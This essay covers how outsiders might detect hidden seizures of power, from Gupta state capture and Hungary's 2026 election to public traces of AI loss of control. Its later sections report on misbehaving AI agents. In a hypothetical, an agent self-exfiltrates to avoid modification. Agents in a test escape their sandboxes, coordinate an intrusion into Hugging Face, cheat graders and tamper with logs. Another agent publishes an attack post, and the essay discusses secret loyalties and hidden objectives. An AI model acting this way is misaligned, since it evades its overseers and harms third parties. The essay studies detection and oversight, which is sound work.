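A commission of inquiry under the judge Raymond Zondo heard more than 300 witnesses and published its findings in 2022. It concluded that the Gupta brothers, three businessmen, had captured important parts of the state with the help of President Jacob Zuma. Zuma and the Guptas denied wrongdoing. Allies of the family had obtained senior posts in state-owned companies, which then awarded contracts that benefited the family. The commission estimated that state capture had tainted about 57 billion rand of public spending, nearly all of it at the freight company Transnet and the electricity company Eskom. The cost of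 1,064 locomotives for Transnet rose from 38.6 billion rand to 54.5 billion. A Chinese manufacturer had agreed to pay companies linked to the Guptas about a fifth of the value of its contracts.

The secret payments were hard to see from outside, but many of the warning signs were public years before:

| Date | What the public could learn |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | A Gupta-owned newspaper named Transnet's next chief executive about two months before his appointment |
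| April 2013 | A jet carrying guests to a Gupta family wedding landed at an air force base |
| December 2015 | Zuma replaced his finance minister with a little-known member of parliament, the rand fell sharply, and four days later he replaced the newcomer |
| March 2016 | The deputy finance minister said that the Guptas had offered him the top job |
| November 2016 | The Public Protector, an official watchdog, published a report on the family's influence |
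| 2017 | Journalists published leaked emails from the Guptas' businesses |

The newspaper story is the kind of evidence Dahl recommended, because it shows who knew about a decision first. Newspapers get scoops, so one correct prediction proves little. A pattern would be stronger evidence, such as the same family's newspaper repeatedly correctly predicting who would head companies that later gave the family contracts. The deputy minister's statement was much stronger evidence than the story. A private businessman is very unlikely to offer someone a cabinet post in a state where the president makes his own appointments, so the main question was whether the deputy minister was telling the truth.

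By the end of 2016, South Africans had ample warning, but the ruling party had a majority in parliament and repeatedly voted to keep Zuma in office. The inquiry happened because other institutions still worked. The Public Protector had called for a commission led by a judge whom the chief justice, rather than Zuma, would choose. Zuma challenged this in court and lost in December 2017. If he had also controlled the courts, outsiders would probably still have had the warning signs in the table, but not the bank records and sworn testimony that the commission used to explain them.

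## Elections that tested the diagnosis: Hungary and the United States in 2026

Even where bribes and contracts show who has captured a state, an election can show whether voters are still able to remove him. By 2022 some scholars believed that Hungarians could no longer vote out their prime minister, Viktor Orbán, but they did so in April 2026. Americans voted in midterm elections that November, after Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt had argued that the US government was authoritarian too.

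### How Fidesz rewrote the rules

In 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022), by the Princeton sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, describes what followed. Fidesz amended the constitution twelve times in its first year, then replaced it after nine days of parliamentary debate. It also drew new constituencies in private, ranging from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, with the large ones in left-wing areas. According to one study's calculations, Fidesz would win ten more seats than the left if they received equal numbers of votes.

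Fidesz also chose the leading members of the constitutional court, the supreme court, the prosecution service and the media regulator, according to *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, Hispán's (2026) report to the Council of Europe's assembly. The government stopped advertising with critical newspapers and broadcasters, and when these got into trouble, Orbán's friends bought many of them cheaply. After the 2018 election, loyal owners handed more than 500 outlets to a single foundation.

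*The Autocracy Playbook* (Saravakos, 2026) reports that Hungary's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023. V-Dem dates the end of Hungarian democracy to 2018, and the European Parliament called the country an electoral autocracy in 2022.

### What scholars expected

Orbán won his fourth consecutive election in 2022. Scheppele then wrote that Orbán could "remain in power indefinitely" as long as he controlled the election rules. *Why They Win*, a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argued that elections could not replace such a regime until it faced a serious economic crisis.

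Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, emerged as Orbán's main challenger in 2024, and his party, Tisza, overtook Fidesz in most independent polls. Some experts still expected Orbán to win, including Gábor Török, a leading Hungarian political scientist, about a year and a half after Magyar's rise began, according to Daily News Hungary's *Senior political scientist's striking prognosis*. By January 2026, Csaky, in *Can Hungary's opposition win and restore democracy?* (2026), thought Orbán could lose. Shortly before the vote, Hegedüs (2026) ranked a clear opposition victory as the most likely of five scenarios, a rigged election third, a postponed or annulled election fourth, and a free Fidesz victory last. Four days before the election, the answer in Chatham House's *Can Viktor Orbán lose Hungary's high-stakes election?* (2026) was "Perhaps".

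Scheppele's 2022 forecast failed on its own terms, because Orbán still controlled the election rules when he lost. The Verfassungsblog commentary did better, since by 2026 Hungarians had lived through economic stagnation and very high inflation, though "serious economic crisis" is vague enough to describe many bad years. The later forecasters were more open to a defeat because the polls had changed, and the polls were a better guide to the result than the constitution. The rules had hardly become fairer, since Fidesz had redrawn constituencies again in 2024 and abolished limits on campaign spending in 2025.

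### The result

Hungarians voted on 12 April 2026, with a record turnout of 79.56%. The table gives the final vote shares from Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) and the seats from bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026), with Fidesz's 2022 result for comparison:

| Party and year | Share of party-list vote | Seats (of 199) | Share of seats |
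|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza, 2026 | 53.2% | 141 | 71% |
| Fidesz, 2026 | 38.6% | 52 | 26% |
| Mi Hazánk (far right), 2026 | 5.6% | 6 | 3% |
| Fidesz, 2022 | 54% | 135 | 68% |

Orbán conceded that evening. Laczó (2026) notes that this was unexpectedly early, and that many people had feared a state of emergency.

Fidesz's electoral system gave its opponent much the same bonus it had given Fidesz. Of the seats in parliament, 106 go to whoever comes first in a constituency, and a compensation rule adds to the largest party's lead. Fidesz had relied on small rural constituencies, where a seat took fewer votes to win. Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day. On the election-night count, his party won 93 constituencies, compared with 88 for Orbán's in 2022.

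International observers of Hungary's April 2026 election found that voters had a genuine choice but that the parties did not compete on equal terms. On the public news channel M1, the government and Fidesz received about 65% of the airtime, mostly neutral or positive, while Tisza received 29%, mostly negative. Tisza also had no vote on the National Election Commission, because a 2022 amendment had taken voting rights away from delegates of parties outside parliament (ODIHR, *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026*, 2026).

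### What the new government found and changed

Magyar became prime minister in May and inherited a state full of Fidesz appointees. The terms of the election commission's elected members, for example, run until September 2031. *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (Szelényi, 2026) reports that in June the EU was still withholding €16 billion over breaches of the rule of law. The Mathias Corvinus Collegium, an educational foundation close to Fidesz, held €1.5 billion in assets that had come from public money.

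The new government set up an agency to recover stolen public assets and began the process of joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office. It also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had used to intimidate civil society groups. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, expects asset recovery to be slow, partly because Fidesz had legalized much of its corruption.

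The president, Tamás Sulyok, was harder to remove. The previous parliament had elected him in 2024, and Magyar called him Orbán's puppet. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6 to pass a constitutional amendment that ended his term. Samanyolu Haber's *Macaristan 16 yıllık baskıcı rejimi tasfiye ediyor* (2026) reported that Fidesz boycotted the vote and called the amendment an attack on the democratic order. Sulyok opposed the amendment but signed it, saying he had no choice, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

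A disagreement like this helps show who holds power. An Orbán loyalist wanted to keep his office, the new majority wanted him out, and he went. But Tisza could remove him only because it had 141 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. With 132, one too few, it would still have governed with a large majority, but Orbán's appointees could have obstructed it for years.

Magyar's critics object that he is using the same concentrated powers as Orbán. Tisza governs without coalition partners, is rewriting the constitution alone and has suspended the news on public television while it reforms the broadcaster. *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?* (Szijarto, 2026) urges the party to use its supermajority cautiously. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026), also by Scheppele, gives good reason to worry about a relapse. It cites research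 on democracies that had recovered from autocratic capture in the past thirty years, 90% of which began a new decline within five years.

An outsider who counted only constitutional amendments and dismissals of officials might be unable to distinguish Magyar's first months from Orbán's. The powers Magyar gives up are more informative. Parliament has limited prime ministers to two terms, which should bind him as well. A harder test is whether Tisza changes the electoral system before the next election, since the winner's bonus now favours the party.

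### Three readings of the defeat

Some conservatives concluded that the ratings had been wrong. The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels' False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) argued that the election had disproved years of claims that nobody could beat Orbán. Kedhi (2026), in *On Autocracy, Hungary, and the Cost of Crying Wolf*, added that Orbán had accepted every defeat. Orbán may instead have tilted the contest heavily without ever making his power decisive. Good Politics/Bad Politics' *Democracy's Revival in Hungary* calls his advantage large but not insurmountable. Or his power may have been decisive, and he lost it by misjudging the voters, his opponent or his own electoral system.

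Kapelner (2026), in *Was Hungary a Democracy All Along?*, argues that the defeat cannot decide what kind of regime Hungary had, because democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes can all lose power. This is true, but they aren't equally likely to lose it in this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider had weighed the three possibilities before the election:

| Reading | Probability before | Chance of a defeat and peaceful handover | Probability after |
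|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary democracy | 20% | 50% | 42% |
| Tilted but not decisive | 50% | 25% | 52% |
| Decisive power | 30% | 5% | 6% |

The 5% allows for a ruler who could have stayed in power but blundered. On these figures, the defeat makes decisive power much less likely but does little to distinguish between the other two readings. The observers' findings help there, because a government in an ordinary democracy would rarely get two thirds of the airtime on public television news or keep the leading opposition party from voting on the election commission.

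The ratings therefore hold up better than the boldest forecasts. Hispán describes an electoral autocracy as a system in which voters can still bring about change but the governing party has entrenched advantages. Orbán's defeat is consistent with that description, but not with the claim that he could stay as long as he controlled the rules. Critics of the ratings can fairly fault people who heard "autocracy" and told the public that he could not lose.

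It is harder to tell whether Orbán had only tilted power in his favour or had held decisive power and lost it by mistake. Végh (2026) argues in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that large-scale fraud or repression would have destroyed the democratic façade on which his rule depended and badly hurt an economy that needed foreign investment. If so, he may never have had a workable way to stay in power. Whistleblowers from the police and the army had also come forward before the election, so he could not count on everyone in those forces.

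Records from Orbán's last weeks in office could settle the question. If he ordered officials to annul the result and they refused, his power was not decisive. If they were ready to obey but he relied on flattering polls until it was too late, he misjudged his chances. If he considered annulment and decided the consequences would be too severe, the second reading is closer to the truth. The new government now controls the archives, but they may have gaps, since a document shredder is among the items on display in Orbán's former headquarters.

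The size of the defeat also limits what we can learn from it. Orbán lost by more than 14 points, and Talking Points Memo's *Three Lessons From Hungary on How to Beat Competitive Authoritarianism* suggests that Fidesz saw the margins were too wide to challenge credibly. Nobody knows whether he would have accepted a one-point defeat. The result also doesn't show how much power he had in 2018, when the opposition was divided and the economy was stronger, and he may have been unbeatable then.

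### The American midterms

Levitsky and colleagues claimed that the United States had become competitive authoritarian largely because people risked retaliation for opposing the government. They thought the opposition could still win. Early in 2026 they pointed to independent courts, professional armed forces, powerful state governors, a united Democratic Party and a president with approval ratings in the low 40s. They also cited India in 1977, where Indira Gandhi lost an election that she had called while many opposition leaders were in prison.

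One objection is that Levitsky and colleagues drew the line between democracy and authoritarianism in the wrong place. V-Dem stopped classing the United States as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years, but still classed it as an electoral democracy (The Irish Times, 2026). Freedom House still rated it Free. Another objection is that earlier presidents such as Nixon also abused their powers, though Levitsky and colleagues consider those abuses more limited.

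Their label is also hard to test because it fits almost any election result: an opposition win can be taken to show that the regime is competitive, and a loss that it is authoritarian. But they also thought some manipulation was likely, such as voter intimidation, restrictions on access to the ballot, or a refusal to accept results in some districts. Outsiders can check these predictions against court files and local counts, whoever won nationally.

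The Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, as Reuters reported that month. The result is strong evidence that the president's party had not made itself unbeatable, but only weak evidence about whether the country is competitive authoritarian or a flawed democracy, because the president's party usually loses ground in midterms and can do so under either kind of regime. The presidency was not on the ballot, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it were.

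Levitsky and colleagues also accuse Trump of cancelling spending that Congress had approved and imposing tariffs without its consent. If they are right, the opposition could win seats in a legislature that the president can ignore. What happens after the election is therefore a better test than the result. Suppose Congress refuses to fund a programme that the president wants. Winning seats has changed who decides if the programme stops, but not if he pays for it anyway and the courts cannot stop him.

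### What an election cannot test

Elections are rare. Hungary held only three parliamentary elections between those of 2010 and 2026, and Orbán won them all. Outsiders could learn little from these wins, because a leader who can't be removed wins elections just as a popular one does. A defeat is much more informative, but a ruler who expects to lose may postpone the vote. Outsiders may therefore have to wait many years for an informative result, and the ruler can entrench himself further in the meantime.

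An election also tests only the power of the people on the ballot. Magyar could identify many of Orbán's appointees by looking up who had appointed them. A patron who secretly paid politicians in both parties would leave no such record, and he could keep all of his control whichever party won.

An AI system with a secret loyalty might survive a change of government even more easily. Suppose ministries use it to draft regulations and choose whom to hire. A new prime minister would replace the ministers within days but probably keep the system, because the ministries could not work without it. The outgoing ministers might be unable to warn their successors because they never knew about the loyalty.

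Outsiders could list the decisions that the winners promised to reverse and check a year later which still stood. New governments break promises for many reasons, most often a lack of money or votes. It would be more suspicious if a government with plenty of both kept failing to reverse decisions that benefited one company.

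## Public traces of AI systems and of shrinking human influence

A newly elected government can search the files of the ministries it takes over, but outsiders have to rely on what is public. If they suspect that an AI system is making the decisions, or that someone secretly controls one, they have to look for traces such as strange conversations that users post online or unusual purchases by a ministry. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) was an early attempt to list these traces and judge how useful each one is. It was based on twelve weeks of work, including interviews with 14 experts in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence (analysis that uses only publicly available information).

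### An escaped agent and an authorised system

Bollinger and colleagues use two scenarios. In one, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks without waiting for instructions at each step) learns that its developer may soon modify it. It uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside servers, and it earns money by finding software bugs and spends it on more computing power. When researchers try to isolate it, copies are already running elsewhere.

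In the other scenario, a defence ministry openly puts an AI system in charge of supplies. The system begins to reroute supplies and choose suppliers based on its own assessments, and its explanations satisfy the officials who ask. After six months, the ministry can't easily overrule it without disrupting its own operations. This scenario more closely resembles a hidden seizure because every office and procedure is still in place.

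Bollinger and colleagues think the ministry scenario requires only what AI systems can already do. They point to an Amazon coding agent that had a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild a live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. The escaped agent would need more ability, but it would also leave more traces, since it would have to get servers and money from somewhere, while the ministry's system already has everything it needs.

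The table lists their twelve traces, in simplified wording:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users in which an AI disobeys or manipulates | High | High |
| Work that goes far beyond the task, or is far too sophisticated for it | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run the most capable models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
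| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of a system | Low without regulators' access | High |
| Purchases, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity and leaked keys in public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Weak security at companies that supply AI systems | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
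| Decisions reached by routes no person would take | Medium | Medium |
| Activity that never stops or is too fast for a human | Medium | Low |

Only the first two rate high on both counts, and the second is less accessible than its rating suggests. An outsider can't tell whether a system has done far more than its task required without knowing the task, which a ministry will rarely publish.

The experts disagreed about whether network traffic could reveal an escaped agent. The most capable models run in a few data centres, so an escaped agent that relies on one has to keep sending requests there. One interviewee called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Another thought trying to tell agents from people by technical traces was futile, because both increasingly use the same devices and channels. So many developers now use these models that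 an escaped agent's requests would be hard to pick out, and most outsiders can't see the traffic.

Purchasing records are more promising for the ministry scenario because many of them are public and go back decades. An outsider could check whether a ministry's spending shifted towards fewer suppliers after it adopted an AI system. But a minister who steers contracts to his friends would produce the same pattern, so the records might show that something had changed but not who was behind it.

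Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The best evidence is in logs that AI companies and cloud providers keep private. The ratings are also untested, because nobody had confirmed a real incident to test them on when the paper came out in June 2026. Bollinger and colleagues also deliberately exclude human misuse of AI, so the study doesn't cover a system that secretly serves one minister, although such a system might leave much the same traces as one that has slipped out of human control by itself.

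### What users post online

Researchers already monitor the first trace in the table on a large scale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches the social network X for posts in which people share their conversations with AI systems. The observatory looks for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that the system's developers or users don't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

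Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how it works. They collected posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap AI model discarded the obviously irrelevant ones. A more capable model scored the rest from 0 to 9 and kept those with at least 5, which meant clear evidence of misbehaviour that an ordinary error explained less well. The researchers then merged posts about the same event. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the numbers fell like this:

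| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Nearly three quarters of the incidents got the minimum score of 5. None got a 9, and only one got an 8. In that case, an AI agent proposed a change to a widely used piece of free software, and the volunteer who maintained it rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released its instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like this.

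The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about AI misbehaviour doesn't fully explain the increase. But the researchers don't know how many people were using AI agents in each month. If five times as many people were using them by March, the agents might have behaved no worse than before.

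IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the Observatory's later figures as 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 so far that year. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) led with the rise between June and July. If the Observatory was still counting in the same way, however, July's total was slightly below that of the month ending in mid-March, so a single month's jump is weak evidence of a trend.

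Some of the posts may be fake. The scoring model is supposed to give lower scores to jokes, advertisements and doubtful screenshots. Its scores agreed well with two human experts' scores, but the comparison covered only 52 posts. Someone who wanted to discredit the count could flood X with invented incidents. X's owner also develops AI models and could cut off the researchers' access to posts.

The larger problem for detecting a hidden seizure is that an incident can reach X only if a user notices that something is wrong and is free to post about it. Programmers will post when an agent deletes their files, but officials in a defence ministry can't post their conversations with an AI system. Users whom a system successfully deceives won't know to complain.

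### The break-in at Hugging Face

About three weeks after Bollinger and colleagues published, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they exchanged some 70,000 messages and files.

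Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI later worked out what had happened and hired outside firms to check its main findings. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

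Almost none of the twelve traces would have helped an outsider discover this. The prototype had no public users to post their conversations, and it ran on OpenAI's own computers, so no other company was supplying the model. The agents did leave evidence at Hugging Face, where they uploaded malicious datasets and used stolen credentials to propose a change with a harmless-looking description to a private code repository. Hugging Face's staff could have found this evidence, but it would have looked like the work of human hackers. Only OpenAI's records could show that hundreds of its agents had planned the attack together.

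The public learned about the incident in stages, mostly from OpenAI. In July the company announced that its agents had broken in to steal the solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August. Three outside researchers published their own report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked for METR, which tests AI models independently of the companies that make them, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

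The outside researchers revised the earlier account. They found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the exercises were scored, rather than stealing the answers. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs.

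The agents had found ways to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of their own work, which matters for anyone who has to rely on a company's records. They were mostly trying to fool a scoring program and seldom seemed to be hiding from people. Agents that did want to hide from people might have left investigators much less evidence.

The outside researchers depended on OpenAI for everything they saw. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they note. But OpenAI limited their study to the period 7–13 July. This excluded 19 July, when five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The researchers also couldn't question the prototype, because OpenAI had shut it down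 and restricted access to it.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they used another OpenAI model to go through the transcripts, even though that model had played a small part in the attack. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, one commenter complained that the team was too small and its remit too narrow. Another pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the researchers return twice when their first two days were not enough. Someone later objected to calling such an investigation independent when the company could refuse access next time.

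OpenAI could still switch the prototype off, so the break-in was not loss of control in the strictest sense, which requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control. The break-in is also hard to place on the warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, because it began as a controlled test and ended on another company's servers. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use.

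The victim of an attack like this may go to the press or the police even if the AI company says nothing, but a hidden seizure may have no such victim. If the prototype had quietly helped one of OpenAI's executives instead of attacking a website, no other company would have had any evidence of it.

### When people slowly lose influence

People might also lose power without an escape, an attack or a plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they can't neglect people for long. If AI takes over the work, that dependence disappears and people's ability to steer weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, has less reason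 to respond to citizens who pay it little.

People might fail to notice their influence shrinking because the economy could grow quickly, and most people could become richer from investments or government payments, while they made fewer and fewer of the decisions. High growth and rising incomes would then not be evidence that people were still in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence directly. The table sets out their main suggestions and how much of each anyone has collected:

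| Area | What to measure | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers' share of national income | Long official series |
| Economy | Major business decisions that AI makes, and money it spends unsupervised | No regular statistics |
| Culture | Share of popular content that AI produces | Estimates from software that guesses who wrote a text |
| Politics | Complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them | Occasional academic counts |
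| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy-making and security services | Partial lists, such as those US federal agencies publish |
| Politics | Whether voters still affect what governments do | Occasional studies, such as Gilens and Page's |

The best data are on workers' share of national income, which in the United States has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. A fall to 30% within ten years would be strong evidence that the economy needed people less. It would not show whether shareholders, a government or the AI systems themselves had gained power. The share could also stay high after people had lost influence. If a company keeps its managers on full pay to sign whatever its AI system recommends, their salaries still count as workers' income.

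Counting the business decisions that AI makes would be more informative but much harder. A manager who asks an AI system for three options and picks the first has arguably made the decision herself. Researchers would need a rule for such cases, and companies would have to open their records.

Outsiders could more easily track where a government's money comes from. Most rich countries already publish enough data to calculate the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages. If that share collapsed, the government would depend less on its citizens' work, regardless of what its officials said about democracy.

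### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for three risks to individual users: Claude might encourage a user to believe something false, the user might let Claude make his moral judgements, or he might hand over personal decisions, for instance by sending his girlfriend messages exactly as Claude had written them.

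To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated each risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a sample that people also rated, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

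The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, because most people who regret following advice don't go back to tell the chatbot.

Moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common, particularly from about June 2025, in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed or because different people were rating it. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so complaints would be a poor way to find them.

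These figures provide little evidence about who runs a country. A person can follow a chatbot's advice about his marriage and still vote as he likes. The study's method would be more useful for detecting a seizure if applied to the conversations of ministers, judges and generals, but outsiders would struggle to get these. Even this study was possible only because Anthropic let researchers analyse its users' conversations. The researchers published their instructions to the rating model, so other companies could repeat the work if they wanted to.

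### Why heavy use is weak evidence

Outsiders can't tell whether officials have lost control just by measuring how much they use AI, as Sharma and colleagues explain. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but he still decides where to go. People also defer to doctors for good reasons. Relying on AI is a sign of lost control if it leads people to believe false things or to act against their own values.

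A survey that measures only how much an institution uses AI won't show whether the institution has handed over its authority. Two benefits offices could get the same score because each accepts 95% of an AI system's recommendations. In one, the system is a useful tool, because officials check a random sample of cases and their decision stands when they overrule it. The other has handed over its authority, because nobody has time to read the cases and the supplier has to approve any change.

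Outsiders could tell whether an office's staff or its AI system makes the decisions by looking at cases where the two disagree, as they could with an official and the businessman suspected of controlling him. They could count how often staff overrule the system, whether those reversals stand, and how many appeals from the public succeed. If staff very rarely overrule the system, they may be deferring to it, or its decisions may simply be good. Knowing whether the office can still work when the system is down for a week would help.

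One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected many people to give up control through laziness, because they check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful. Traces of the AI system's behaviour would not reveal this change in people's behaviour. Offices could measure how carefully staff check by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation and recording whether anyone catches it. If they published the results every year, outsiders could see whether checking was getting worse.

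### Looking for a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is harder to find than carelessness, because whoever put it there wants it hidden. The system might behave perfectly in millions of conversations and favour its master only when a particular contract or investigation comes up. Neither the Observatory nor a study of ordinary conversations would be likely to catch that.

Anthropic has tested whether auditors can find a hidden goal by examining the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scorer that rates answers during training. For instance, the model learned that the scorer supposedly gave higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It did not readily reveal what it was doing. Four teams who knew nothing about this goal then looked for anything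 worrying.

Three of the teams could inspect the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find the goal.

The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had limited access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The test was also easier than a real search for a secret loyalty, because the goal affected everyday answers and the teams had reason to expect to find something. The training data even included documents that described the scorer's flaws, so a team could find the explanation in writing. An executive planning a seizure of power would probably try to remove such documents from the training data before auditors arrived, and could give the auditors a clean copy of the model while customers got a different one.

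A clean result from an audit with limited access should reassure outsiders very little. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit with full access would detect a secret loyalty 75% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. If an audit with limited access would detect it 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a loyalty that a capable company has tried to hide.

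### Seeing inside AI companies

If an AI company's leaders alone had a model far better than all the others, they might not need to secretly make other people's AI systems loyal to them. To judge that risk, outsiders would want to know how good the company's unreleased models are, how fast they are improving, and who can use them.

Analysts can learn some of this from public sources by following the construction of large data centres on satellite photographs, reading job advertisements and noticing when safety researchers resign. In March 2026, people learned about Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview and the company's assessment of its risks because Anthropic had left the material unsecured online. Bollinger and colleagues cite this as a success for open sources, but it was also an accident, and a company can learn from it to secure its files.

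The best outside evidence so far on the speed of progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

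Outsiders can test the models that Anthropic releases, so they could have noticed some of the acceleration, but not how much of it came from AI doing the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the report would have misled readers who relied on it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. This may well be true, since competitors would value details of how to make research faster. But an executive with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers of the published version can't check whether it is the real one, so they have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

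In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, The Decoder describes METR's proposal that companies log incidents in which their agents misbehave, and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. This regular system would improve on occasional invitations to investigate, but it would still depend on the companies' consent unless a law required it. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates air crashes, whether or not the company agrees.

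Courts can already force some companies to disclose evidence. In November 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. If the case goes ahead, lawyers may obtain records that OpenAI did not show to METR. But such a case can start only after somebody learns about an incident, and the company's leaders could delay it for years.

Regular visits by auditors would also make a refusal more informative, even if a company could legally refuse them. Today a refusal means very little, because companies refuse most outsiders most of the time. If METR had visited a company every three months for several years and the company suddenly turned it away, people would have good reason to ask what had changed.

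## Signals arranged in advance: warrant canaries, public logs and orders of last resort

A refused visit is informative only if people expected the visit. Some internet companies use the same principle to get around secret government orders. In the United States, the FBI can send a company a national security letter, which demands data about customers without a judge's prior approval and often forbids the company to reveal that the letter exists. So some companies regularly publish a statement that they have never received one. If a letter arrives, the company leaves the statement out of its next report, and readers can draw their own conclusion. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* explains that the name for such a statement, a warrant canary, comes from the birds that warned coal miners of carbon monoxide by falling ill first. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is an American digital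 rights group.)

Warrant canaries are meant for people who want to tell the truth but aren't allowed to. After a hidden seizure of power, a judge or central bank governor might be in the same position.

### What Reddit left out

In January 2015, the discussion site Reddit published a report listing 55 requests for user data. According to Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie*, Reddit added that as of 29 January it had never received a national security letter or any other classified request, and that it would try to let the public know if it ever did. The next annual report, published on 31 March 2016, omitted this statement. When users asked about it, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been advised not to comment either way, Fortune (2016) reported.

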